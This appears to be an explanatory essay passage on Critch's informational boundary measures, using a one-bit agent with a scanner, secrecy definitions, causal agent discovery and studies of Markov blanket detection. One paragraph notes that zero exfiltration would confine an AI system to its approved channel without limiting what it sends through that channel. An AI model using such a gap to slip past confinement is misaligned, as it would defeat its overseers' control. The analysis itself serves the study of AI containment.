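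Secrecy also depends on what the observer already knows. When the scanner reads the masked bit, exfiltration is 1 bit whether or not Lucy has a copy of the key, but she learns Heidi's bit if she has the key and nothing about it otherwise. A definition in terms of Lucy's knowledge distinguishes these cases because her local state includes any key she has.

Probabilistic definitions of secrecy can be criticized for depending on prior probabilities, but exfiltration depends on them too. If Heidi's bit is 1 in 99 cases out of 100, the scanner's plain reading of it counts as only 0.08 bits of exfiltration, and if the bit is always 1, it counts as zero. Possibilistic definitions avoid this dependence because they need only a list of the runs that can happen.

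A more serious objection is that what an observer knows does not show how they learned it. Lucy ends up knowing the same thing whether Heidi confides in her or the scanner reads Heidi's mind, but most people would call only the second a violation. Exfiltration is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Halpern and O'Neill suggest removing permitted facts from the list of secrets, but this does not help, because once Lucy is permitted to know the bit, she is also permitted to learn it from the scanner.

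If Heidi and Lucy read the same newspaper, Lucy learns something about what Heidi knows without anyone wronging Heidi. Exfiltration from Heidi is zero, as it should be. It is also zero if a clinic sends Heidi's diagnosis to both of them, but then she has reason to complain. A definition based on knowledge can distinguish these cases if the designer protects the diagnosis but not the headlines.

Each approach lacks something the other has, and Askarov and Sabelfeld's gradual release suggests a way to combine them. Under their rule, the set of secrets an attacker considers possible may shrink only at outputs that a programmer has marked. With Heidi's announcements marked, the rule accepts her confiding in Lucy and rejects both the scanner's plain reading and the clinic's letter. It also accepts the masked reading if Lucy has no key. Someone must still decide which of Heidi's actions to mark,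 and a blush and a confession under threat would be hard cases.

The exemption for actions is a larger gap when the goal is to confine an AI system. Zero exfiltration would mean that the system affects the outside world only through its approved channel, but it would not limit what the system sends through that channel. The high user signals through the exclusive-or machine only by choosing what to type, so Critch's measure would find no exfiltration there.

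### Which histories count

Critch calculates his measures from a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. An online commenter who had been trying to apply them to simulated worlds later objected that this leaves the choice of distribution too open. One example was a glider, a moving pattern in a simulation called Lenia. If every history in the distribution shows a glider drifting through an empty world, many arbitrary boundaries will have low infiltration and exfiltration, because hardly anything happens. If the histories include obstacles and bullets, the arbitrary boundaries should fail the test and the glider's should pass, but someone has to decide how many bullets to include.

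The same problem arises with the one-bit agent. Suppose the scanner reads Heidi's bit only when the scanner's switch is on, and the switch is part of the environment. If the switch is on in a fraction p of the histories, exfiltration at that step is p bits. If it is never on, the formula gives zero, although Heidi has no protection against anyone who turns the switch on.

The commenter proposed starting from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires bullets in random directions, and testing a boundary by intervening on them. In the example, turning on the scanner would reveal the hole in Heidi's boundary whatever the distribution. However, one must then choose which interventions to count instead of which histories. If every possible intervention counts, nobody has a boundary, because a surgeon could open anyone's skull. Critch's distribution at least represents what is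 likely to happen.

The commenter also conceded that Critch's definition is already causal in a trivial sense, because it describes the world completely. Given a complete description, the inside can improve a prediction of the next outside state only if that state depends on the inside. Real data always leave something out. Suppose a third party sends Heidi a random bit now and sends Lucy the same bit one step later. The formula gives 1 bit of exfiltration from Heidi, who has revealed nothing, if the data omit the third party, and zero if they include it as part of the environment.

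A commenter replied by asking whether mutual information and causation might be linked closely enough for one to stand in for the other. They had found nothing useful on this and guessed that informational and causal separation would need separate measures. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) tries to link the two by writing both transfer entropy and a measure based on interventions as forms of conditional mutual information, and relating them through synergy and redundancy. James and colleagues had conjectured that Ay and Polani's interventional measure has the same fault as transfer entropy, so intervening may not be enough to identify a bit's source. The guess about separate measures fits the one-bit agent, where an announcement or a common source gives Lucy full knowledge without any exfiltration.

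The commenter wanted to build on *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, which defines agents causally, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents*, a post about the same work, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow through a pipe. The rock is not an agent, because its size would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Showing this requires changing the pipe, since no record of the rock in the original pipe would reveal it. The method can identify agents, but it does not define what would count as a leak from one. It also requires someone to have already described the world in terms of suitable variables.

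### Finding the boundary

Critch's idea resembles one from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as having a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. Abram Demski argued that such a blanket cannot mark the boundary of an agent that moves in response to what it perceives. If a grasshopper may jump left or right, no fixed set of places will always be its skin. He withdrew the argument after a reply persuaded him that the blanket can be a quantity such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is, rather than a set of fixed places. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* records the exchange, including a remark that handling the movement remains tricky.

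*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that most work in Friston's tradition assumes that a Markov blanket exists and specifies its location in advance. The paper develops algorithms that detect blankets instead.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested a proposed Markov blanket on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. A blanket should remove the dependence between inside and outside. Pearson defined the inside as the average concentration of one chemical in a spot's core, the outside as its average concentration in a ring around the spot, and the blanket as the net flow of two chemicals across the spot's edge.

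| What one already knows | Dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 bits |
| Flow across the edge | 0.19 bits |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.09 bits |

Conditioning on the flow made the dependence between the two sides 73% stronger. The flow depends on the difference between the sides, so once the flow is known, each side gives information about the other, just as a key gives information about the message once the ciphertext is known. A band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius did separate the inside from what lay beyond the band, though Pearson says this would happen in any short-range field. These figures compare the two sides at the same moment, so they do not measure exfiltration. They show that conditioning on a plausible boundary can create dependence as well as remove it, and Critch's formulas also condition on the boundary.

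*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) looked for agents in unlabelled data from a simulation. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a blanket. Since every real boundary leaks, it tolerates a little remaining mutual information, ε. Agents that shared resources soon merged into one, and so did separate solar panels that all responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data, and that it would struggle with people because nobody can observe their insides in enough detail.

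The test requires the next inside and the next environment to be independent, given the current inside, inputs and outputs. On the one-bit agent, it detects infiltration but not exfiltration. If the scanner copies Heidi's bit to Lucy, the current inside already determines both Heidi's next state and what Lucy sees, so the two are trivially independent, and Heidi passes the test even though Lucy has learned her bit.
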